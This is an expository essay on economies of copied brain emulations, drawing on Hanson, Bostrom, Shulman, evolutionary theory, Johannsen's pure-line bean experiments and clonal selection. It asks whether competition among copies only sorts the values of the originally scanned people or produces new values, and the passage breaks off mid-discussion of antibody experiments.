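# Selection among copies of a few scanned people and how far it can shift their values

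## Workers copied from a few scanned people

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, recording its cells and their connections, and then build a software model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough model would talk, reason and work much as the scanned person does. Because the model would be a file, whoever held it could start a second copy, or a millionth, for little more than the price of the hardware. In an economy staffed by such copies, nearly all the workers could come from a few scanned people, with employers copying the highest earners most. Writers on the subject disagree about whether heavy copying would set human values evolving again or would only change whose values are common.

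An emulation is a software model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or admit to having none. Similarly, a model that only imitates a person's recorded opinions is a poor guide to what that person would care about in situations the records don't cover.

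No one has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues list complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly, and the largest comparable map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced a model of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body. When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had not released the part that connected the brain model to the body.

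A template is a scanned person who serves as a source of copies, and the pool is the set of templates available for copying. A clan is all the copies that descend from one template, whatever has happened to them since.

### Hanson's baseline

The economist Robin Hanson gives the fullest account of such an economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). He had been writing about emulations, which he calls "ems", since 1994. He assumes that ems are cheap to make, markets are competitive and regulation is light, and then applies standard economics. He also assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so engineers can usefully change an em only through a limited set of small adjustments, which he calls tweaks. The workers in his scenario are therefore recognisably human. They remember a childhood, have friends and colleagues, and mostly do office jobs in virtual reality.

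A firm can train one em as a lawyer "and then make a billion copies who are all good lawyers", as Hanson told Gizmodo. Each copy starts with the memories and mental habits of the em it came from, and its experience diverges from then on. Since one mind can fill any number of jobs, employers have little reason to settle for the second-best candidate. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, whose members he compares to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. A thousand scanned people would be about one in eight million of the world's population.

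Wages fall because labour can be manufactured. Anyone who can run another copy for less than it will earn has a reason to do so. Each copy adds to the supply of labour and pushes wages down, until they are close to the cost of renting the machine. The owner of the only template could prevent this by limiting copies, as a monopolist limits output, but this is hard to sustain with a thousand rival templates. Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand scanned humans have entered the market and a thousand useful tweaks exist.

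At such wages, small differences in ability matter a lot. Suppose a day's hardware costs 100 units and competition has pushed the price of a standard day's work down to 100 too. A clan whose members do 3 per cent more than the standard earns 103 a day and can pay for more copies, while one whose members do 3 per cent less earns 97 and cannot cover its hardware costs. Hanson's factor of four allows more slack, and a slightly inferior clan could survive for some time on pay of twice its costs. It would still lose work to better clans, because an employer with an empty machine would load the better worker. Hanson expects the em economy to eliminate less productive workers and practices faster than ours does.

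It may also do so quickly in calendar time, since he expects the economy to double every few weeks or months. While the economy doubles ten times, a clan that keeps pace grows about a thousandfold. A clan that grows a tenth more slowly doubles only nine times and ends with half its former share.

Hanson offers these figures as educated guesses, but the problem of selection would be much the same with three hundred clans or three thousand. It requires a small pool of people, cheap copying and competition over who gets copied. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, interprets Hanson as believing that at most a thousand brains would supply all the variation in values and productivity that the em economy requires. If so, nearly everything that a later population of billions or trillions cares about would already have been present in the people who were scanned.

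### Copying and the conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population will change.

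Lewontin pointed out that selection requires little. Traits can be inherited through genes, the rest of the cell or culture, as long as offspring resemble their parents. Selection can also occur without scarcity. When two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, selection favors the one that divides faster. He applied the same reasoning to molecules, cells and whole populations.

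In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) corrected the third condition, arguing that the trait has to be heritable but success does not. If tall parents have more children than short ones, and height runs in families, average height rises in the next generation even if tall and short people then reproduce equally. He also considered the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant, since preference and choice play a part in many cases that biologists call natural. An employer's decision about whom to copy can therefore count as selection in the full sense.

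Neither author was writing about emulated workers, but copying them meets all three conditions. Templates vary in temperament, skill and outlook. They differ in success because some earn more than others, and their earnings pay for copies. Inheritance is closer than in ordinary human reproduction. A child receives half of each parent's genes and none of their memories, while a new copy receives the whole adult mind, including whatever its predecessor learned or came to believe.

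None of Lewontin's three conditions concerns where variation comes from. Selection may act only on types that existed at the start, or new types may keep appearing. Without new types, a population can meet the conditions for a while, use up its variation, and stop changing. Godfrey-Smith notes that some accounts of Darwinism centre on cumulative selection, in which change builds on earlier change, but he leaves out that restriction to cover simpler cases too.

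### Sorting and new variation

Sorting only changes how common existing types are, while new variation adds types that were not in the pool at the start. The difference shows up in an economy of only two clans.

Suppose the value is willingness to work, measured as how many of every hundred spare hours a worker would freely give to a paid job. Members of clan A score 80 and members of clan B score 40. Each clan starts with a hundred copies. Clan A doubles every round and clan B doubles every second round. These growth rates come from an example of Godfrey-Smith's in which two types both copy themselves faithfully, but one does so twice as fast.

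| Round | Copies of A | Copies of B | Share of A | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 60 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 67% | 66.7 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 72 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,200 | 97% | 78.8 |

The average rises by almost 19 points in ten rounds, although every member of clan A still scores 80 and every member of clan B still scores 40. The shift does not require reproduction. If the owners of the machines had made no new copies and simply deleted half of clan B at the outset, the average would have risen immediately to 66.7. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling and is inclined to treat it as one part of natural selection rather than the whole process, but it affects the average in the same way as copying.

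The average in this example also cannot pass 80, however long competition runs, because no one in the economy scores higher. Competition between the clans ends once clan B is gone. Lewontin described the same end point for simple selection between two types of pollen, where the better type takes over completely "barring an occasional mutant". New variation, like that mutant, can raise the limit. A tweak might turn one member of clan A into a worker who scores 90 and passes the change on to its own copies, or someone might scan a third person who scores 95. If such additions keep coming, the population can end up with scores that none of the original templates had.

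Biologists have had to separate the two processes in real populations. Lewontin discussed the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet's theory that the body holds a great variety of cells, each making one antibody, and that an infection sorts them by causing the matching cells to multiply. The theory requires on the order of ten thousand cell types to exist before the infection, and in 1970 it was unclear whether each had its own gene or whether a few genes mutated rapidly to produce them all. The matching cells would multiply the same way in either case, so watching one type spread does not reveal how its rivals and successors arise.

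Hanson's scenario allows tweaks and later scans, so it is not a pure case of sorting. Assuming a strictly fixed pool simplifies the scenario, which is useful because it isolates what competition can do with only the people already scanned.

### Values and their average

Values here are what a mind cares about and how it trades those things off. They include how much pay a worker would give up for leisure, how much weight it gives to strangers compared with members of its own clan, and its attitude to ending after a single task. That attitude matters in practice in Hanson's economy, where short-lived copies that he calls spurs do most of the work. Describing a shift in values requires treating them as traits that can be scored and averaged, which is a considerable idealisation.

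Workers with different values can also behave the same way. Hanson suggests that ems might work twelve hours of each subjective day. If pay barely covers hardware, members of clan B have to work those hours too, though they would much rather stop. An observer counting hours would find no difference between the clans and might conclude that the whole population had come to love work, when half of it was working only to pay for hardware.

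Tracking a shift in values requires measuring their spread as well as their average. In the two-clan example, the average score is 60 at the start, but no worker has that score. An average can also stay the same while the population changes drastically. If three clans of equal size score 20, 50 and 80, and the middle clan displaces the other two, the average stays at 50 but all disagreement disappears. For many purposes, such as voting or the chance that somebody objects to a bad plan, that would be a larger change than a ten-point drift in the average.

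The average values of a population of ems depend on how its members are weighted. Hanson's ems run at very different speeds, with managers and programmers among the fast ones. Ten copies running at a thousand times human speed live through as much experience in a day as ten thousand copies running at human speed. The slow clan then makes up 99.9 per cent of the population by headcount but only half by experience. Partly for this reason, Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly, and he considers weighting votes by speed. Weighting by wealth could give yet another average.

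Finally, employers choose clans on earnings, but they also get the rest of the template's traits, including its religion, its politics and its feelings about animals. In the two-clan example, the average moves by the same amount whether clan A's members earn more because they like work or because they are better lawyers who happen to like work. With thousands of evenly matched templates, such chance pairings of skill and values might largely cancel out, but with a handful of dominant clans they could shape the values of a civilisation.

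If the pool of templates is fixed, competition can shift the population's values only by making some templates more common and others rarer. With two clans, the limit is the higher of their two scores. With a thousand templates, values have a much wider range in which to shift. How far they shift depends on how widely the templates differ and how closely their values correlate with their earnings, which plant and animal breeders relate through the breeder's equation.

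## The view that copying people makes human values evolve again

Some writers on emulation expect competition to do far more than change how many copies each of a few scanned people has. They think human values have hardly evolved for centuries because people reproduce too slowly, and that cheap copying would restart that evolution. It might eventually produce minds whose values no living person shares. Hanson made this case in the 1990s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman later drew more pessimistic conclusions from it.

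### Hanson's argument from the speed of copying

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, calls emulations "uploads" and begins with ordinary human reproduction. If children tend to inherit their parents' values, the values of people with many descendants spread. After enough generations, a species should have values that favour the largest population its technology can support, and the fastest population growth as technology improves. Hanson thinks our taste for comfort, leisure and friendship once helped populations grow in this way. He regards Europe's declining populations as a temporary aberration that arose because the human environment has changed faster than values could adapt.

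Hanson argues that values can stay linked to number of descendants even though people also pick up values from outside the family, because people can inherit their openness to outside values. A lineage whose members readily adopt a preference for small families will leave fewer descendants than one whose members resist it.

All this takes a long time, and the last few centuries of rising incomes cover only about a dozen generations. Hanson's example of a fast-growing group is the Hutterites, a religious community in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century. If all nine survive and a generation lasts 26 years, such a group doubles about every twelve years. Even so, it could still be a small minority by the time technology has transformed the society around it.

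Copying removes this brake. A copy needs no childhood or schooling, so the number of emulations can grow as fast as people can build and buy the hardware. Copying also passes on values more reliably than upbringing does, so Hanson thinks outside ideas would interfere less.

Hanson argues that as copies multiply and wages fall, emulations that dislike a hard life stop making copies, while those that would rather have a hard life than none continue. Soon the dominant values are those of "the few initial uploads with the most extreme values", the ones willing to work for the least pay per unit of output. A fast worker can count as cheap by this measure even on decent hourly pay. If typical values stayed typical, the number of copies would stop growing early, because most people capable of productive work would refuse to make copies for a life at subsistence.

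Investors would speed this up. Lenders financing new copies would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, since they are the most likely to repay. Lenders might even try drugs or torture on copies, restarting from the same saved state after each failure. Hanson does not advocate this, and he suspects that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary. He also expects members of a million-copy clan to try to be different from each other, as he says identical twins do when they live together. He cites no study for this comparison, and twins are weak evidence for how members of such a large clan would behave, since each has only one twin to differ from.

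Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever values earn a lineage the most wealth for buying further copies in the long run. Wanting as many copies as possible would not be enough, because an emulation that copies itself recklessly gains numbers for a while and then runs short of money. Leisure would last only where it keeps workers productive enough to cover its cost.

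Selection would also shift attitudes to death. Suppose a copy could start a business that might earn a lot but will probably fail, leaving the copy unable to afford the computer it runs on. A copy that regards this as dying won't start the business. Another may regard it as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because its lineage loses only the experiences since the last copy was made. That lineage will take the risk and occasionally earn a large return.

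Hanson adds in a footnote that lineages should come to judge short-run gambles by roughly the logarithm of their returns. For example, a lineage might stake all its wealth each month on a venture that is equally likely to multiply it by 2.2 or by 0.4. A good month and a bad month together leave 2.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 of the original wealth, so the lineage will most likely shrink if it keeps playing, even though the average multiple is 1.3. The average logarithm of the two returns is negative, so a lineage that judges by logarithms turns the venture down.

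Hanson considers the wish for children the hardest value to change. Even if emulating a child's development were possible, raising a child would usually be a poor investment because adult copies could start work immediately.

Hanson extended the general argument in *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that human desires are a mix of habits that helped our ancestors reproduce but can fail to do so when the environment changes. A creature that directly wanted descendants could work out how to have them in any environment. He therefore predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

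### What Bostrom thinks competition could remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues against the belief that evolution tends toward better things. He says nobody has good grounds for confidence that unguided competition would preserve what people care about, and he describes two scenarios in which it would not, though he does not predict disaster.

Bostrom calls one of his scenarios "The Mindless Outsourcers". Engineers learn to isolate parts of an emulated mind, such as those for arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Standard modules work together more easily, so competition favours standardisation. Emulations start renting better arithmetic modules instead of doing arithmetic themselves, and later let executive modules manage their lives. Some keep their faculties for pleasure, like people who grow their own vegetables, and lose business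 to those that outsource them. The economy could end up full of complex, productive systems that aren't conscious. Bostrom admits that human-sized bundles of abilities may turn out to be the most efficient, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it.

In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds stay conscious but their lives become bleak. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship partly because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If fitness comes to depend on relentless work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, those dispositions may no longer be an advantage.

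Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as advertisements, as the peacock's tail does. A display that takes a lot of resources is hard to fake, so others can use it to judge the quality of whoever makes it. But many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which copies don't need, and an auditor who can inspect a mind directly may provide the same information with fewer resources. Many displays are also worthless in themselves, and Bostrom gives the example of macho posturing that leads to gang violence.

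The people who love play might keep their numbers and still become a tiny share of the population, as clan B did in the two-clan example. Bostrom distinguishes this from dying out but would still count it as a disaster, because minds with no interest in anything he considers worthwhile would take resources that others could have used better.

### Why he wants a single authority

Bostrom considers two remedies. A society could try to stop minds with ruthlessly competitive values from arising, or it could change the rules so that such minds no longer win.

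Emulations could check each copy against the original before running it, and error-correcting codes could make accidental changes negligible. But new kinds of mind can also arise when people recombine modules, add new capacities or grow up and learn, and banning all of that would stop society from changing. Bostrom argues that even a perfect ban would fail, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead. Their copies would spread, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population.

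The remaining option is to change the rules, perhaps by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their human range of interests. A single country could do this within its borders, but it would then grow more slowly than countries that pursued only output, and selection would resume between countries. Governments that expected this might abandon their subsidies before other countries overtook them.

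Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and that secures its own enforcement, as long as it has no outside competitor.

Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, argued about how far ordinary law could control this selection. Hughes, a bioethicist, wanted a limit of 50 hours' work a week, a ban on drugs and chips that make workers loyal, and a rule reserving at least 30 per cent of an emulation's processing for its own enrichment. Such laws would change which traits succeed. Hanson replied with an example in which hardware costs $1 a year per emulation and the law sets wages at $100 a year.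 A business with 10,000 employees would pay them $1,000,000 a year. Its founder could instead run 10,000 secret copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the machines, and his copies are unlikely to complain. Preventing this would mean inspecting every suitable computer and ensuring that no jurisdiction had laxer rules. Both men agreed that enforcement would require global governance.

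In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI defines an evolutionary future as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. World government or strong coordination between separate powers could prevent it, and Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton covers much of this. But Assadi adds a condition that requires no coordination. If defence is much easier than attack, a community can keep its unprofitable customs because its richer neighbours cannot conquer it.

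Hanson agrees that a strong government over the whole of civilisation could stop values from evolving, but in the 2021 Overcoming Bias post he opposes doing so. He fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot while clinging to its old values.

### Shulman's self-sacrificing clans

Competition may also favour groups over individuals. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, which in practice mostly means accepting deletion.

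Deleting copies raises output because human performance varies so much with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A clan could save one member's state at its sharpest, start a copy from it whenever a short job came in, and delete that copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An emulation that wanted to go on living would try to escape. A willing clan could also raise its output by training many copies and keeping the best. It could sell a rare skill at a profit without relying on patents or police, since no member would undercut the others by making copies of its own. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets such a clan outbid everyone else for machines.

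Shulman believes that some people already have attitudes that would let them accept deletion for the sake of other copies. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that survival matters less than psychological connection to whoever comes next. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. As Shulman notes, the survey asked about a successor, but a member of a superorganism may have to die for a sibling copied from the same ancestor. Opinions about a thought experiment are also a poor guide to how people would act when facing deletion. But Shulman's argument doesn't require everyone to share one philosophy. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her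 life's projects.

The same willingness would matter in war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would find that terrible. A superorganism could use captured resources to restore its population from saved states, and its members might see the losses as routine. A country that banned superorganisms would also fall behind economically, perhaps within weeks. Like Bostrom, Shulman thinks only a singleton could resist these pressures.

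He also thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to build. A government could staff its army and police with copies from one saved state and replace them before their loyalties drifted. Rival clans could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams whose members were regularly reset to their saved states, so neither side would need to fear that inspectors would carry its secrets home. Shulman expects this to reduce the risk of unrestrained competition but raise the risk of a permanent tyranny.

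Until a singleton exists, clans have strong reasons to experiment with the emulation software. An alteration might raise output but also risk causing insanity or changing the worker's values. A clan that refuses it could fall below subsistence, so others adopt it despite the risk. Shulman warns that this might produce a population with "quite inhuman values". He recommends choosing, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations carefully, so that any singleton they form stays closer to human concerns.

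### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson replied in October 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, also on Overcoming Bias. He agrees that coordination brings large gains but doubts that shared values are an easy way to get it. Organisms and firms both have a good deal of loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. For example, a team is more united than a company, and a company more than a nation.

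Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that any number of minds could share. In a real mind, values may be tangled up with skills and habits, so copies that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things. Finding and correcting every divergence could take a lot of work. A clan could avoid this by running only brief copies of one central emulation. But then it has no easy way to combine what its copies learn in different jobs, and an emulation that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thinks that evolution and culture have already made humans good at belonging to loyal teams, and that training people to be more loyal might reduce their mental agility.

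Property rights, contracts and trade could instead provide most of the gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land, and this did not require making them parts of a superorganism. Emulations have a further advantage, since a person can agree to the terms of a copy's life before making it. For example, the copy might receive a certain sum at the start and have its life ended when it can no longer pay its way. Hanson grants that this would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but he expects much weaker selection than a superorganism would need. Any economy of emulations also needs property rights to stop theft between clans, so applying them within a clan would require little more.

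In a note added later the same day, he concedes that all the workers in some range of jobs may be copies of one highly trained emulation, and that these copies will find it a little easier to agree. He sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation. A reader of the post raised a different objection, that shared values are not enough for a superorganism. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, they will still refuse to die for each other.

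### Which steps need new variation

Hanson (1997) asks in *Evolved Preferences* whether evolutionary pressures will "change the distribution of values" in our descendants. Sorting among existing values can do that alone, but many of the predictions above go further. A step in a prediction needs only sorting if it could still happen even if every emulation kept the values of the person it came from for as long as it ran. Otherwise it needs new variation, which might come from ageing, hardship, training or altered software.

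| Author | Step in the argument | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | People willing to work for the lowest wages come to dominate | Sorting |
| Hanson | Values go on changing after those people dominate | New variation |
| Hanson | Lineages reach the values that maximise long-run wealth | New variation, unless a template already has them |
| Bostrom | People who gladly copy themselves and give up leisure take over | Sorting |
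| Bostrom | Minds hand over their faculties until nobody is conscious | New variation |
| Shulman | Clans that accept deletion outbid the others | Sorting, if suitable templates exist |
| Shulman | Clans strengthen their members' loyalty through training | New variation |
| Shulman | The population ends up with "quite inhuman values" | New variation |
| Hanson's reply | People who accept the terms of their copies' lives become more common | Sorting |
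| Hanson's reply | Copies in different jobs come to want different things | New variation |

None of these authors said the pool would stay fixed, so needing new variation is not a mistake in itself. Bostrom and Shulman state where much of the new variation would come from. The assumption that it will arise is harder to spot when an author describes where selection will end up. Selection can spread the values that maximise a lineage's long-run wealth only after somebody has them. Sorting can find the closest match among the templates, perhaps a frugal and tireless investor who hardly fears deletion. That person may still love music and miss their children. Getting from that person to a mind that wants only descendants would take a series of changes, each appearing in some copy and spreading from it.

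Hanson writes in his 1994 essay that once the most extreme of the initial uploads dominate, further change depends on how fast people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. The reliable copying he describes speeds up sorting because a successful clan passes on its values intact, but it also shuts out many of the errors and outside influences that could produce new values.

Bostrom's world of endless work can arise without any change in values, and he allows that some lovers of play might survive by permanently suppressing their inclinations. For sorting to remove the love of play itself, at least one template would have to lack it, and that template's clan would have to beat all the others.

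Shulman's superorganisms are most stable when they return to saved states, which removes new variation as it appears. If a clan did this strictly, its values would not change. The "quite inhuman values" come from clans that alter their members to try to raise output. Hanson's objection about lost innovation suggests why few clans would keep returning strictly to saved states, since improving the workers means letting at least some copies change.

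Emulations' values could also change without deliberate engineering or competition between variants. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* collects the value shifts that Hanson predicts in *The Age of Em*. One shift results from sorting, because selection favours people who consider a life with little leisure worth living. But Hanson also expects low incomes to push emulations back toward the values of farming societies, with more weight on religion, self-sacrifice and hard work. In that case the same mind changes its values because it has become poor, so a clan's values could change without the clan gaining or losing any members.

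The argument for a singleton holds under either process, since a country that subsidises leisure loses ground to one that doesn't, even if nobody's values ever change. But the singleton's task would be very different in each case. Bostrom rejects prevention partly because ruthlessly competitive people already exist and would have to vanish. If a thousand templates supply every worker, it would be enough not to scan those people. That would still take a global agreement, because a rival state could scan them and copy them by the million. With new variation, the singleton would also have to monitor the copies of everyone it had approved for as long as they kept learning.

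## The view that copying only changes how common each scanned person is

The opposing view is that competition can make some scanned people extremely common and others rare, but cannot create a mind that nobody scanned. If this is right, interviewing the original people would be enough to find the most extreme values such an economy could ever contain.

### Hanson's claim about the human range

Hanson comes closest to stating this view. In *The Age of Em* he writes that emulations may differ psychologically from the average human, but that "almost all are near the range of human variation". In his 1994 essay he had expected selection to continue until lineages held whatever values brought the most wealth in the long run. The book's claim fits his assumption that engineers can make only limited tweaks to emulations, so employers have to find good workers rather than design them.

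People vary widely, and a whole population can fall at one end of the human range. Because productive workers get copied, Hanson expects emulations to be unusually conscientious, agreeable, calm and religious, and more likely to be married and to get up early. Plenty of living people fit this description, so the population would be strange only in that nearly everyone fit it.

Hanson writes "near" the human range, which leaves room for his tweaks, and the era he describes might last only a year or two. But his typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so almost all minds would have to stay near that range through one or two thousand years of experience.

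He does not support the claim with population biology, and no writer on emulation appears to have applied the breeder's equation or immunology's clonal selection theory to copied minds. The biological case for the view is therefore an analogy that its sources never intended. Beans and antibody-producing cells are the most useful comparisons, because in both a large population can descend from one individual, as a clan descends from one template.

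### Nineteen lines of beans

In the late nineteenth century, the English scientist Francis Galton measured how closely children resemble their parents. Parents three inches taller than average had children who were, on average, two inches taller than average. Galton's followers, led by the mathematician Karl Pearson, concluded that children inherit part of every ordinary difference between people. Pearson calculated how many generations of choosing extreme parents it would take to establish a stable new type. By the same reasoning, a farmer who planted only the heaviest beans each year could keep making beans heavier.

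The Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen (1903), in *About Darwinism*, disagreed. He pointed out that a population can be a mixture of several types, and that an average across the mixture reveals little about heredity in any one of them. To separate the types, he used plants that fertilise themselves, such as beans, barley and peas. Such a plant has only one ancestor in each generation, whereas a person has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, any of whom may have contributed to a trait. Johannsen called all the descendants of one self-fertilising plant a "pure line".

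Churchill (1974), in *William Johannsen and the Genotype Concept*, reconstructs the main experiment. In the autumn of 1900 Johannsen took 5,000 seeds at random from a uniform stock of princess beans. The next spring he planted the 25 lightest, the 25 heaviest and 100 of average weight in numbered plots, so he could trace each new bean to its mother. The results matched Galton's. Heavy beans had heavier offspring than light beans did, but in both groups the offspring were closer to the average than their mothers had been.

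Johannsen then regrouped the large and small mother beans by the average weight of their offspring instead of by their own weight. The new curve had two peaks. Beans that looked alike had produced very different offspring, which suggested that the apparently uniform stock contained more than one hereditary type.

In 1902 he planted every seed from 19 of the plants he had grown the year before. He chose plants that had produced many seeds so that each would give him a good range of light and heavy beans to compare. This gave him 19 pure lines, with a record of each bean's mother and grandmother. Within a line, the heaviest and lightest beans had offspring of about the same average weight. That average depended on the line, and the weights of the mother and grandmother beans made no difference.

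When Johannsen added the lines together, Galton's pattern returned. LON-CAPA's *The Behaviour of Genes in Populations*, an online teaching page, reproduces Johannsen's counts for about 5,500 beans from a mixed population, with weights in hundredths of a gram.

| Weight of mother bean | Average weight of offspring |
|---|---|
| 20 | 43.8 |
| 30 | 44.5 |
| 40 | 46.2 |
| 50 | 48.9 |
| 60 | 51.9 |
| 70 | 56.0 |

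LON-CAPA prints an average of 44.2 for mothers weighing 40, but the counts in that row average 46.2. Mothers at the two ends of the table differ by 50 units and their offspring by about 12, so roughly a quarter of the difference carried over. From these figures alone, one would conclude that planting heavy beans produces heavier beans, which is correct for the mixed population.

### Why selection worked between lines and failed within them

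A single plant produces seeds of different weights, partly because a pod's position affects how much nourishment its seeds receive. *What is Pure Line theory?*, a set of study notes by The Agricos, explains that repeated self-fertilisation makes a line genetically uniform. Within such a line, a bean that grew large in a good position has no better heredity than a small one from the same plant, so choosing among the seeds selects only for differences in how they grew.

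In a mixed stock, a heavy bean might come from a heavy line, or it might be an unusually heavy bean from a medium one. Suppose a farmer picks 100 beans weighing 70, 80 from a line that averages 58 and 20 from a line that averages 48. Their offspring will average (80 × 58 + 20 × 48) / 100 = 56, which happens to match the last row of the table. If the farmer picks heavy beans again the next year, fewer of them will come from the medium line. With 95 from the heavy line and 5 from the medium one, the next average will be 57.5. Once every bean belongs to the heavy line, the farmer can keep picking heavy beans for decades without raising the average above 58.

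Johannsen described this process as an incomplete sorting of lines already present. He noted that the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries had reached a similar conclusion from the experience of practical breeders, who found that selection for one property approaches its limit within a few generations. *Digitalizing breeding in plants*, a review of breeding methods, similarly concludes from Johannsen's work that selection can eliminate variation but cannot create it.

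The farmer's sorting is slow because a bean's weight is poor evidence of its line. Johannsen credited the French breeder Louis Vilmorin with a better method, judging each plant separately by its offspring. An employer of emulations would have even better information, because they would know each applicant's clan and could look up what its other members earned. One worker's good week would then be much less misleading. The gains from sorting templates should therefore run out sooner than the gains from sorting beans.

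Johannsen's method would also provide a test of the view. Churchill describes Johannsen's favourite demonstration, in which several distinct lines, each with its own bell-shaped spread of weights, add up to a single bell curve that looks like one natural type. In 1909 Johannsen coined the word "phenotype" for a type identified from appearances in this way, and "genotype" for the hereditary type behind them. A monthly opinion poll of a billion emulations would hide the differences between clans in the same way. If enthusiasm for work rose from one poll to the next, individual workers might be changing their minds, or enthusiastic clans might be growing. Polling each clan separately would distinguish the two. If the overall average rose while every clan's own average stayed flat, the whole change would be due to sorting.

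Geneticists soon drew too broad a conclusion from the bean result. *Johannsen Coins the Terms Gene, Genotype, and Phenotype* (Stevenson, 2023) describes two American pure-line studies from 1908, one by Herbert Spencer Jennings on the single-celled *Paramecium* and one by Raymond Pearl on fowls. Colleagues took both as support for Johannsen, although some of the conclusions were wrong. By 1910 most geneticists rejected any significant role for natural selection in evolution. At about the same time, William Castle was showing by experiment that selection does act, and Edward East and Herman Nilsson-Ehle were showing how Mendel's separate hereditary factors could produce smooth variation in a trait.

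Those findings do not contradict the bean experiment, because mating combines genes in new ways and may give a breeder types that neither parent's line contained. Johannsen left open what happens in populations whose lines constantly cross. Self-fertilising beans avoid this complication, as do emulations that reproduce only by copying. A lawyer's clan and an engineer's clan cannot produce a descendant with traits from both unless someone learns to recombine parts of minds, as Bostrom imagined.

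### Whether antigens mould antibodies or select them

Immunologists argued for half a century over whether the body builds a new response to each infection or already has one. An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular target, such as part of a bacterium, and an antigen is a substance that provokes the body to make antibodies. In 1900 the German physician Paul Ehrlich proposed that cells already carry many kinds of receptor, and that an antigen causes a cell to make more of whichever kind it binds. Karl Landsteiner and others then found that animals could make antibodies against synthetic chemicals not found in nature. This made Ehrlich's proposal seem absurd, because it meant that a rabbit already had an antibody for a substance a chemist had just invented.

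The alternative was that the antigen moulds the antibody. In the version the chemist Linus Pauling published in 1940, all antibodies are nearly the same chain of amino acids, and each chain takes its final shape by folding against an antigen, like wax pressed against a coin. An animal would then need no stock of antibody types. This easily explained the response to new chemicals, but it was harder to explain why animals go on making antibodies after the antigen seems to have gone, why they respond faster and more strongly the second time, and why they don't normally attack their own tissues.

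In 1955 the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne revived the idea of selection. He proposed that the blood contains small amounts of many different antibodies before any infection. In his theory, an antigen attaches to the antibodies that happen to fit it and carries them to cells, which make more of them. The weak point was that nobody knew of a way for a cell to copy a protein it had picked up.

Macfarlane Burnet and David Talmage independently solved this problem in 1957 by proposing that antigens select cells. Burnet's version, clonal selection, is the theory that Lewontin discussed. Each cell displays its one kind of antibody on its surface, and an antigen binds to the few cells that match. These cells multiply into clones that release large amounts of the antibody. Some of their descendants survive the infection, so the body starts with more matching cells the next time. Burnet also proposed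 that, early in life, the body destroys cells that react to its own tissues before they can multiply.

Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg tested the theory in 1958 by checking whether a single cell could make antibodies against two antigens. A cell that meets both might be expected to do so if antigens mould antibodies, but it should make antibodies against only one if every cell is committed in advance. They immunised rats against two strains of *Salmonella*, isolated single cells from the rats' lymph nodes in tiny droplets, and added bacteria from each strain. Antibodies against a strain stop its bacteria from swimming. Some of the cells stopped one strain and some the other, but none stopped both.

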